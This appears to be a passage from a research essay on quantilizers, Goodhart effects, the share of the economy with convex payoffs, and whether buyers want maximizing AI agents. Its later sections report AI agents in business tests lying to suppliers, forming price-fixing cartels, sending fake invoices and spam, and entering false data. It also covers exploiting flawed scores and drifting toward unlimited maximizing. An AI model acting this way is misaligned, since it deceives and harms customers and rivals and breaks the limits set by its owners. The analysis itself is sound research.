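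A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that taking the best of N samples is simpler than using a quantilizer and almost as good. Harm is then limited to N times that of the source distribution. If values follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the best of 1,000 samples is worth about 89 times the mean on average, compared with 100 times for a quantilizer that draws from the top 0.1 percent. One round of generating and filtering with a trusted generator is therefore close to a quantilizer.

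How much value this restraint gives up depends on the tail. For a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the top fraction q is worth on average

q^(−1/α)

times the overall mean. The table compares this with a normal distribution.

| Fraction q | Limit on expected harm, relative to the source | Normal: standard deviations above the mean | Pareto, exponent 1.5: multiple of the mean | Pareto, exponent 1.12: multiple of the mean |
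|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1.8 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 100 times | 2.7 | 22 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 3.4 | 100 | 477 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 4.0 | 464 | 3,727 |

Suppose the values of plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1 percent of plans instead of the top 0.1 percent gives up about 5 percent of the expected value. If the values instead follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, it gives up 78 percent.

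But when the exponent is above 1, value grows more slowly than the harm limit, so beyond some point, reducing restraint further isn't worthwhile. Suppose a source's plans earn an average of $1 million and cause an average of $100,000 in hidden harm, and the exponent is 1.5. Drawing from the top 10 percent then earns at least $3.6 million after subtracting the worst possible expected harm. The top 1 percent earns at least $11.5 million, and the best choice, the top 0.34 percent, earns at least $14.8 million. At 0.1 percent, the harm could cancel the entire gain. A buyer who has to pay for the harm would therefore stop well short of maximizing, but one who can leave it to others would keep lowering q.

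If the exponent were below 1, the guaranteed result would keep improving as q fell. *When to use quantilization* treats this case as pathological, because the source's average value would have to be infinite. But the case may be realistic, since estimates of the exponent are about 0.7 for the financial returns from patents and 1.12, just above 1, for startup exits.

However, those exponents describe how investments turned out, while a quantilizer ranks options by their expected value. Lottery winnings have a very heavy tail, but every ticket in a draw has the same expected value, so choosing the "best" 0.1 percent of tickets gains nothing. Venture investors are in a similar position when they can't tell which startup will become a giant. Restraint gives up the most value when a few options are far better than the rest and the agent can recognize them in advance.

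### Where the guarantee fails

Taylor's guarantee assumes that an option's hidden effects can be much worse than the source's average, but not much better. Suppose half of a source's plans do $1 million of hidden good and the other half do $1 million of hidden harm. The average effect is zero, so the source looks safe, but a quantilizer could choose only from the harmful half.

Quantilizers also offer weaker protection when decisions are repeated, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a market manipulation requires five unusual trades in a row, and a quantilizer chooses each trade separately from the best 1 percent. The whole sequence can then be up to 100^5, or 10 billion, times as likely as it would be from the trusted source. Systems like AlphaEvolve have the same problem because they select again in every round. Building on each round's selections reduces 10 billion attempts to 500, but it can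 also take these systems very far from anything the original generator would have produced.

Strong selection is a form of optimization, even if no single agent tries to maximize anything. Suppose a generator produces a certain harmful plan once in a million attempts, and the test gives that plan the highest score. The filter will select that plan about 0.1 percent of the time from 1,000 attempts, but almost always from 10 million. Splitting the work among bounded generators prevents any one of them from planning around its overseers over a long period, but selection still favors whatever scores highest.

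### When the test is wrong

That pressure is most dangerous when the test is flawed. Suppose a test measures quality perfectly, except that one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug and gets the maximum score regardless of its quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the winner of 10 candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the winner of 100 is 2.3 better. The winner of 1,000 is only 1.2 better, because it probably won by exploiting the bug. With 10,000 candidates, the winner is on average no better than a candidate chosen at random.

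*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a more general version. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The paper assumes that a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, raising the required score eventually brings the average true value of the candidates that pass back to the average of all candidates, because extremely high scores almost always come from extremely large errors. If the error has a thin enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those that pass keeps rising with the required score. That is why screening more compounds with a weak test still helped a little in the model of drug discovery.

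Kwa and his co-authors note that their model could also describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions, so setting a very high threshold can be as bad as maximizing. But if extraordinary value is more common than extraordinary error, a very high score usually reflects real value. Heavy tails therefore make a filter useless if the error has the heavier tail and very useful if the value does.

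AI companies often penalize a model during training for drifting too far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues show that this doesn't stop the model from exploiting errors in its score when those errors have heavy tails. If one answer in 100,000 exploits an error worth a million points, the model's average score rises by 10 points, even though it behaves normally almost all the time. Capping each answer's score at 10 points would reduce that gain to 0.0001 points.

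In a study of two models that score other models' answers, the scores mostly seemed to have thin tails. But both models were fairly small, and their errors probably weren't independent of answer quality, so this is limited reassurance about the much larger systems of 2026, and even less about tests of trading strategies or drugs.

Experiments with quantilizers also give mixed results. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes agents trained on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, so the agent that maximized its score stayed on a hill. The maximizing agents did badly at the real goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation of human players in only one task and did slightly worse in the other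 two.

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof. Still, as Quanta Magazine points out, people have to check that the statement in Lean matches the problem they wanted to solve. Judging a trading strategy by its past profits, or a drug by its effect on cells in a dish, leaves far more room for error.

### When testing is expensive

In many fields, candidates are cheap to generate but expensive to test. Suppose a crude generator charges $1 per candidate and one in 1,000 works, while a skilled one charges $100 and one in ten works. If a test costs $1, finding a working candidate costs about $2,000 with the crude generator and $1,010 with the skilled one. If a test costs $10,000, those totals rise to about $10 million and $101,000. The generator's skill therefore matters much more when tests are expensive, and producing more candidates is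 a poor substitute for it.

A generator can be useful even when a laboratory can test only a few ideas. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz at Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and its Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. This is a single success, reported by the company that built the system.

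A survey of 637 scientists in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that testing already limits many scientists. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44 percent of those surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

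Checking also uses up part of the almost seven hours a week that AI saves scientists on average. Of the scientists who save time, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were. A longer backlog would matter little if the hypotheses were poor, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

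The ideas may also become less bold. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A research program with a variance payoff depends on rare, extreme successes, so a generator that stays close to familiar ideas could lower the program's value even while producing more ideas. Google DeepMind acknowledges that systems tuned for caution drift toward what people already know, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes.

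Some work allows only one attempt. A lawyer can have an AI draft 100 closing arguments, but she can deliver only one, and she has to choose it by guessing how the judge will react. If she guesses poorly, extra drafts will help her little, just as extra drug candidates help little when the laboratory test is weak.

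## How much of the economy has convex payoffs

No government agency measures payoff curves, so any estimate of how much work has convex payoffs must combine official figures with guesses. The three ways to make an estimate are counting whole sectors, picking out occupations where pay is very unequal, and looking at the tasks people do within a sector. The figures below are for the United States.

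### Counting whole sectors

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the value added by every business, meaning what it sells minus what it buys from other businesses. If a law firm bills $1 million and pays other companies $200,000 for software, rent and expert reports, its value added is $800,000. Adding up revenue instead would count that $200,000 twice. According to the American Medical Association, Americans spent $5.279 trillion on health care in 2024, or 18.0 percent of GDP, which puts GDP at about $29.3 trillion.

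The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* tables give value added for finance, law and entertainment. The best figure for research and development (R&D) is a cost, taken from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, reports spending on prescription drugs, while the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* reports what American drug factories produce. The national accounts have no separate line for software security, so the figure in the last row is an assumption.

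| Sector | 2024 figure | What it measures | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $993 billion | Cost (estimate) | 3.4% | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
| Securities trading and asset management | $430 billion | Value added | 1.5% | U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Legal services | $388 billion | Value added | 1.3% | U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis |
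| Retail prescription drugs | $467 billion | Spending (revenue) | 1.6% | CMS |
| Drug manufacturing | $226 billion | Output (close to revenue) | 0.8% | U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Performing arts, spectator sports and museums | $191 billion | Value added | 0.7% | U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Software security | $90 billion | Assumed spending | 0.3% | None |

The two drug figures overlap because pharmacies sell much of what the factories make. The factory figure is better to use, since retail spending also includes imports and the pharmacies' own share. Drug companies also use their sales to pay for research that is already in the first row. In the agency's business survey, *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, research costs equal 17.8 percent of drug companies' sales. Subtracting that percentage from drug manufacturing leaves $186 billion.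 The sectors then total about $2.3 trillion, or 7.8 percent of GDP.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The R&D total for 2024 relies partly on what companies expected to spend, and in 2023 some companies stopped reporting costs that didn't meet the official definition of R&D, which lowered the total noticeably. Value added in the securities industry halved between 2007 and 2008 and was $492 billion in 2025. GDP excludes gains from rising share prices, so the table omits most of what venture investors make on a company like SpaceX.

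### Looking at pay and competition

Counting sectors misses convex work elsewhere, such as in a software company's sales team or a supermarket chain's head office. Pay gaps within occupations could help find it. One could add up the earnings in every occupation where Epoch AI's ratio of 90th-percentile to median pay is above a cutoff of, say, 3. The ratio is 4.2 for actors and 1.4 for truck drivers.

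But pay within an occupation also varies with experience, hours and the cost of living. Some of the variation comes from promotions, which can raise pay by much more than they raise the value of the work. The ratio also doesn't capture the top 1 percent, where superstar effects are strongest. The government's main wage survey excludes the self-employed, including many law firm partners.

Another possible measure comes from O\*NET, a government database of occupations that contains workers' ratings of how competitive their jobs are. These ratings measure competitive pressure, not how much the payoff grows with better performance. For example, fifty people may compete for a court clerk job, but whoever gets it only has to file documents correctly and on time.

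Neither measure gives a total, but they suggest that the estimate should include some convex work outside the listed sectors. Labor earns roughly 60 percent of GDP, so jobs with convex payoffs outside those sectors would add 5 percentage points to the estimate if they earned one-twelfth of all labor income, or 1 point if they earned one-sixtieth.

### Looking at tasks

Most of the work in these sectors has a bounded payoff. A tablet has to contain the right dose, and making the dose a thousand times more precise would not help the patient. American companies that perform or fund R&D had 23 million employees in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, and only 9 percent of them worked on R&D. About two-thirds of these R&D workers were researchers, and the rest were technicians and support staff.

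Researchers also do a lot of routine work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reproduces O\*NET's list of 14 tasks for medical scientists, ranked by importance, and the top task is following safety procedures with toxic materials. On a generous reading, about half of the tasks, such as planning studies, finding the causes of diseases and competing for grants, have payoffs that keep rising. If half of researchers' work has a convex payoff and none of the support staff's does, the convex share of R&D is about a third.

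Even that may be an overestimate. Two-thirds of American R&D spending goes to development, which turns existing knowledge into new or improved products. Some development only has to meet a fixed standard, such as making a car part that passes a crash test. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics estimates that basic and applied research together cost $325 billion in 2024.

In law, the stakes depend on the client. The quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5411* add up to about $446 billion in revenue for law firms in 2025. About $295 billion of that came from businesses, according to the Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411*. Businesses have the largest disputes, but they also pay lawyers for routine work such as standard leases, employment contracts and annual filings. No official survey shows how lawyers' hours divide between large disputes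 and routine work.

### A low, a middle and a high estimate

The table combines the three methods. Unless the table gives another rule, the low estimate counts a tenth of each sector, the middle estimate counts a third, and the high estimate counts all of it.

| Work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $108 billion (a third of basic and applied research) | $331 billion | $993 billion |
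| Securities trading and asset management | $43 billion | $143 billion | $430 billion |
| Legal services | $26 billion (a tenth of work for businesses) | $64 billion (a quarter of work for businesses) | $388 billion |
| Drug manufacturing, without research | $0 | $0 | $186 billion |
| Entertainment and sport | $19 billion | $64 billion | $191 billion |
| Software security | $9 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
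| Convex work elsewhere | $0 | $293 billion (1% of GDP) | $1,466 billion (5% of GDP) |
| Total | $205 billion | $925 billion | $3,744 billion |
| Share of GDP | 0.7% | 3.2% | 12.8% |

The low estimate assumes that convex payoffs are rare even in the fields known for them. Two-thirds of the middle estimate comes from counting a third of R&D and from the allowance for work elsewhere. Counting half of R&D instead would raise the middle estimate to 3.7 percent, while doubling the assumed spending on software security would add only 0.1 percentage points. The high estimate treats every hour worked in these sectors as convex, including those of a law firm's receptionist, so the true figure is probably well below it.

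These shares depend on today's prices, so AI could change them. If AI halved the cost of all work with bounded payoffs and people kept buying the same amount of it, the convex share in the middle estimate would almost double, from 3.2 to 6.1 percent, without any new convex work.

### Research or broad automation

R&D is the largest sector in the table, and several heads of AI companies expect it to be where AI matters most. Sam Altman has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may surpass everything else. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of the value will instead come from automating ordinary work.

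Erdil and Barnett start from the growth of American labor productivity (output per hour of work), which averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that came from giving workers more equipment, buildings and software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 percentage points a year to R&D funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public R&D, based on a study by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens. Research therefore explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20 percent. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

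They also estimate that a 1 percent increase in labor, which raises output by about 0.6 percent, has around five times the effect of the same increase in R&D. Even if research caused all the growth in productivity that labor and capital don't explain, they calculate that its effect would be only half that of labor.

But a 1 percent increase in labor also costs far more, since the United States spends about 20 times as much on labor as on R&D by Erdil and Barnett's own figures. If a 1 percent increase in research has a fifth of the effect at a twentieth of the cost, an extra dollar adds about four times as much output when spent on research as when spent on labor. This comparison is rough, partly because research takes longer to raise output. Still, it shows that ordinary work can account for most of the total value even when an extra dollar would add more output if spent on research.

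Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research first. In early 2025, they judged that only 6 of the medical scientists' 14 tasks could be done with abstract reasoning alone. AI agents could not yet finish a week's worth of software work then, so AI can probably do more of the tasks now. Tasks such as preparing tissue samples still need a person or a robot in the laboratory.

Their last objection is that if AI research requires both researchers and computing power, adding AI researchers helps less and less while computing power stays fixed. In American manufacturing, economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and capital of 0.7, where anything below 1 means that neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. If the same figure held for AI research, and researchers and computing power mattered equally at the start, even an unlimited number of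 researchers would speed up progress at most about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. If it is 1 or higher, the speedup has no such limit.

### What research returns to society

The case for research is stronger when it includes benefits that the company or university doing the work can't collect. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate these benefits for the whole American economy, which spares them from tracing who gained from each invention. They imagine that the country stops all R&D for one year and then carries on exactly as before. It saves a year of research spending, but everything it would have discovered from then on arrives a year late. The benefit of R&D per dollar of cost is

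(g/r)/(x/y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person that research produces, r is the discount rate (how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed) and x/y is research spending as a share of GDP. With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research spending of 2.7 percent of GDP, the country loses income worth 36 percent of a year's GDP in order to save 2.7 percent. Each dollar of research therefore returns $13.30.

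That figure assumes that R&D causes all the growth in income per person and pays off immediately. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only when companies also buy new equipment, counting that investment as a cost lowers the return to between $4 and $5.30. Other corrections raise the return, because GDP leaves out much of the value of better products and longer lives. Jones and Summers use about $5 as a conservative figure.

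The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If research produces only the 0.4 percentage points of growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to it, the same formula gives a return of about $3 per dollar, or about $2 with an average delay of six and a half years. Research can account for only a fifth of productivity growth and still be an excellent investment, because it costs so little compared with everything else.

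These are average returns, and the next dollar may return less. If growth is proportional to research effort, the next dollar is worth as much as the average one. If growth rises only with the square root of effort, the next dollar is worth at most half as much, and even less if ideas get harder to find. Neither case is convex, so a high return to research doesn't show that its payoffs are convex.

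In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen used changes in tax credits to study what happens when companies do somewhat more research. When a company did more research, other companies working on similar technologies became more productive, while its direct competitors lost business. The gains were larger than the losses, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the company.

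### What "most valuable" means

According to the argument against limited agents, the most valuable work is in domains with convex payoffs. Whether this is true depends on how one measures value.

| Measure of value | Work that probably comes first |
|---|---|
| Total output | Ordinary work with bounded payoffs |
| Steepness of the payoff curve | Races between traders to react first |
| Extra output per dollar spent | Research |
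| What buyers would pay for a slightly better AI model | Contests with very large stakes, such as billion-dollar lawsuits |
| Gain to society per dollar spent | Research, including work that nobody can patent |

Convex work contributes far less to total output than the rest of the economy does. In the middle estimate, a 1 percent gain in the rest of the economy is worth $284 billion a year, and convex work would have to become 31 percent more valuable to match it. A 10 percent improvement in quality would be enough if revenue rose with the cube of quality, as it does for the pianist, but not if much of the gain came at rivals' expense.

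Speed races between traders rank first for how steeply payoffs rise with performance, but they are worth only about $5 billion a year worldwide. American legal services, most of which are fairly routine, produce more than 75 times as much.

Small sectors can matter a lot to companies that sell AI. Suppose businesses use AI for $1 trillion of work, and 3 percent of that work has a convex payoff. A new model makes that 3 percent worth 30 percent more but adds nothing to the rest, where the old model was already good enough. Buyers would pay up to $9 billion extra for the new model, all of it for 3 percent of the work. The claim about "the most valuable work" is therefore much more plausible for the premium on the best models than for AI's total value. But if the new model also made the other 97 percent of the work 1 percent cheaper, that would be worth $9.7 billion, slightly more than the whole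 premium.

Buyers also pay for their own gains even when others lose as a result, as in speed races and lawsuits. But a laboratory whose discovery helps a hundred others may earn nothing from them. Markets therefore offer too little for better AI in research and too much for better AI in some contests. Governments can make up part of the shortfall in research, but federal funding for R&D fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 percent in 2024, while business funding rose to 2.54 percent, so demand for AI in research increasingly depends on what companies can earn from the results.

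## Whether buyers in these fields want agents that maximize

A buyer who pays extra for the strongest AI model wants better work, but may still want an agent that keeps to limits and stops on request. Prices show how much buyers value skill, but whether they want agents that maximize also depends on how such agents behave and who pays for any damage they cause.

### What buyers pay for the best model

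List prices are a poor guide to the premium, because companies charge by the token and a better model may need fewer tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for its new GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks. It therefore cost about the same per task, and it scored slightly higher. On a broader set of tests, the two models tied and Astra cost more.

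Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents run businesses, measured how much money models made in a year from a simulated vending machine (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Astra finished with $15,515 and cost $810 to run, while GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 and cost $104. Paying the $706 premium for Astra brought in $1,087 more, a net gain of $381. With half as many customers, the extra income might be only about $540, and Sol would be the better buy. As in litigation, the premium is worth paying when the stakes are large enough. But these averages come from only a few runs, and Astra's has a margin of error of about $1,074, so we can't be sure that it earns more at all.

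*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for intelligence varied widely between uses and that no single model led in all of them, as we would expect if some buyers have bounded payoffs and others don't. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that when a task cost businesses 1 percent more, they used AI for it only about 0.3 percent less. Businesses therefore seem to care more about what a task is worth than about what the AI costs. However, this figure compares different tasks, not expensive and cheap models doing the same task.

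Some buyers with bounded payoffs will also choose the best model, because even the best is cheap compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) puts the cost of using Astra as an AI engineer at less than $6 an hour. Suppose a weaker model costs $1 an hour, and a person who earns $100 an hour checks the work. Astra is worth the extra cost if it saves her three minutes of checking per hour. Strong sales of the best models are therefore weak evidence that their buyers have convex payoffs.

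### How quickly the premium fades

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves about every three months, and an eightfold difference like the one between Astra and Sol disappears in about ten months. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models that can run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

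A tax preparer who needs a fixed level of skill can save about 92 percent by waiting a year. If a trading fund waits that long, its rivals will already have used the better model to find the same signals, so the fund has to pay the premium again each time a better model comes out. Buyers who compete with each other in this way can therefore provide steady demand for the newest model, even though no single model stays expensive for long.

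Shahidi and colleagues doubt that returns to an agent's quality will rise indefinitely. Once returns level off, companies may offer agents for free and earn money from advertising, as search engines do. A plateau seems plausible for shopping or booking travel, but less so for a lawsuit in which the other side keeps improving too.

### Agents with instructions to maximize profit

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the vending machine test. An agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some go out of business. The instructions state that its "primary goal is to maximize profits" and that only its final bank balance counts. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

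Several models lied and fixed prices. In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and unethical, then considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization".

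These cartels were often unstable. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which every model paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus.

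The table compares the models' conduct with their average balances when each ran a machine alone.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes and proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
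| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old supplier had charged those lower prices.

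The most profitable model never lied, so a high score doesn't require deception. Treating customers honestly also cost little. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds across six Arena games, or about $109 a game, and still won, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 in total.

But the models also differ in skill, so the ranking doesn't show how much any of them gained by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. None of these comparisons changes only the model's goal, so we can't tell how much of the misconduct came from the instruction to maximize.

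### Simulations and real money

One objection is that simulations invite this kind of conduct. People who lie in the board game Diplomacy may be honest at work, and the same could be true of models. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled the paper about the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished 12th. The simulated management never intervened and answered every complaint with the same automatic message, which would be unwise for a real company.

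Tests with real money weaken this objection. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software. When an email service blocked its advertising, Qwen sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work it hadn't done. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so many offers that one job seeker complained publicly. The researchers canceled the invoices. No model earned anything from a customer, and together they spent about $360, plus $2,800 on computing. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a single agent lied, sent spam and lost $447 in a day.

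The same experiment shows that an agent told to maximize may still stop working. Almost every model chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. These agents were willing to use bad means but left much of their time unused, which is close to the opposite of what a buyer would want.

Andon Labs ran a similar test with clearer rules in late November and early December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours, as Faisal reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing, hardly advertised and turned away customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of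 the 12 sales but lost $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 and twice entered false birth dates on forms, which Fable refused to do. Entering false birth dates is much milder than sending fake invoices. The clearer rules may have helped, but the models were also newer.

Astra's first place is weak evidence that caution is profitable, because a three-day test penalizes the spending that a convex payoff requires. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the largest loss, $503, came from a Claude business that printed funeral programs and had made two sales. Suppose a new business has a 10 percent chance of earning $50,000 in its first year and otherwise loses $300. Its expected profit is $4,730, yet nearly every such business would show a loss after three days.

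Models can also drift toward maximizing when their instructions ask for balance, so a buyer who asks for a limited agent may not always get one. *BioBlue* (2025), by Roland Pihlakas and co-authors, tested language models on keeping a quantity near a target over many steps, as the body does with its temperature, and on balancing several goals at once. The models often did well at first, then began pushing one quantity up without limit and neglecting the others, and they usually didn't recover. The tasks were simple and the models were small by the standards of 2026, so newer models may do better.

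### Why owners hold agents back

Grace argues that users have a reason to avoid maximizing agents if such agents tend to cause harm whenever their goals differ slightly from their users'. She expects the market to favor agents that achieve much of what users want without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit. As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer people who follow rules over people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

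She adds that the market will probably still favor more goal-directed agents than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the owners. Suppose each step toward maximizing adds $100,000 to an owner's profit, and the total harm is $10,000 times the square of the number of steps. An owner who pays for all the harm stops at five steps, with a profit of $500,000 and harm of $250,000. An owner who pays for only half of it stops at ten steps, where profit and harm are both $1 million. That owner keeps $500,000 after paying for half the harm, but society gains nothing overall.

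If the payoff is convex enough, there is no stopping point. With a profit of $20,000 times the square of the number of steps, each step earns more than it costs, even for an owner who pays for all the harm. Grace's argument therefore works only if the harm eventually grows faster than the profit. That seems likely for an agent that breaks the law, since one prosecution can cost a company more than years of extra profit. It seems less likely where the owner can expect to escape detection.

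Fable 5 colluded on prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoided what was easy to detect rather than what was most harmful. An owner might be happy with such an agent, but the customers paying higher prices would not be. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high, so that the firms collude without communicating.

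Sellers advertise restraint when it protects the buyer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as one that customers can trust with more work. Its evidence includes a test with difficult or impossible tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test, so the results may favor its new model, but the company evidently thinks customers want an agent that stays within its permissions.

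### Limits in trading, law and medicine

Firms with steep payoff curves seem to buy AI for its skill and its ability to search through options, and leave the final decision to people. The investment manager Man Group said in 2025 that its AlphaGPT system could propose trading signals, code them and test them on past data, but that people reviewed the signals before the firm used them. Law firms do research and write drafts with products such as Harvey, which adapts other companies' models to legal work, and lawyers then check the output.

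Trading firms also cap how much each program can buy or lose. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 when such limits failed. The firm had updated its trading software on only seven of eight servers. On August 1, the eighth started running an old routine that split customers' orders into smaller ones. The routine no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more, and within 45 minutes it had turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined the firm $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to block orders above preset limits.

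Knight's routine was a simple fault rather than an agent pursuing a goal, but it lacked a working stopping rule, and most of the damage fell on Knight itself. If a firm earned an extra $10 million a year by removing its limits, a 2.2 percent yearly chance of a loss as large as Knight's would cancel the gain. A trading firm therefore has good reason to keep such limits even if no regulator requires them.

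In law, the limits mostly protect the court and the other side. American lawyers may not knowingly make false statements to a judge, and they must disclose binding precedents that directly contradict their case, even if their opponents missed them. An agent that maximized only its chance of winning would hide such a precedent. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. That is little compared with the stakes in a large lawsuit, so the risk to a lawyer's license and reputation is probably the stronger deterrent. People who represent themselves have no license to lose, though judges can still penalize them.

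Drug regulation lets companies search as many compounds as they like on a computer. The FDA's draft guidance on AI from January 2025 covers evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness and quality, but excludes drug discovery. Stricter limits begin with trials in people. A company has to name the main outcome of a late-stage trial in advance, which prevents an agent from examining a hundred outcomes and reporting the best one.

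The rules in all three fields restrict the means an agent can use, or when it has to stop, much more than they restrict skill or search. A company can obey them and still compete hard for the best model.

### AI companies as buyers

If any buyers want as much performance as possible, AI companies probably do, because they use their own models to build the next ones and spend heavily to stay ahead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

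Yet in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, the company loses the equivalent of about 2.8 days of work at the old pace. If the model doubles the pace, it loses 14 days. The loss therefore grows as models improve, which is also when a careful check matters most.

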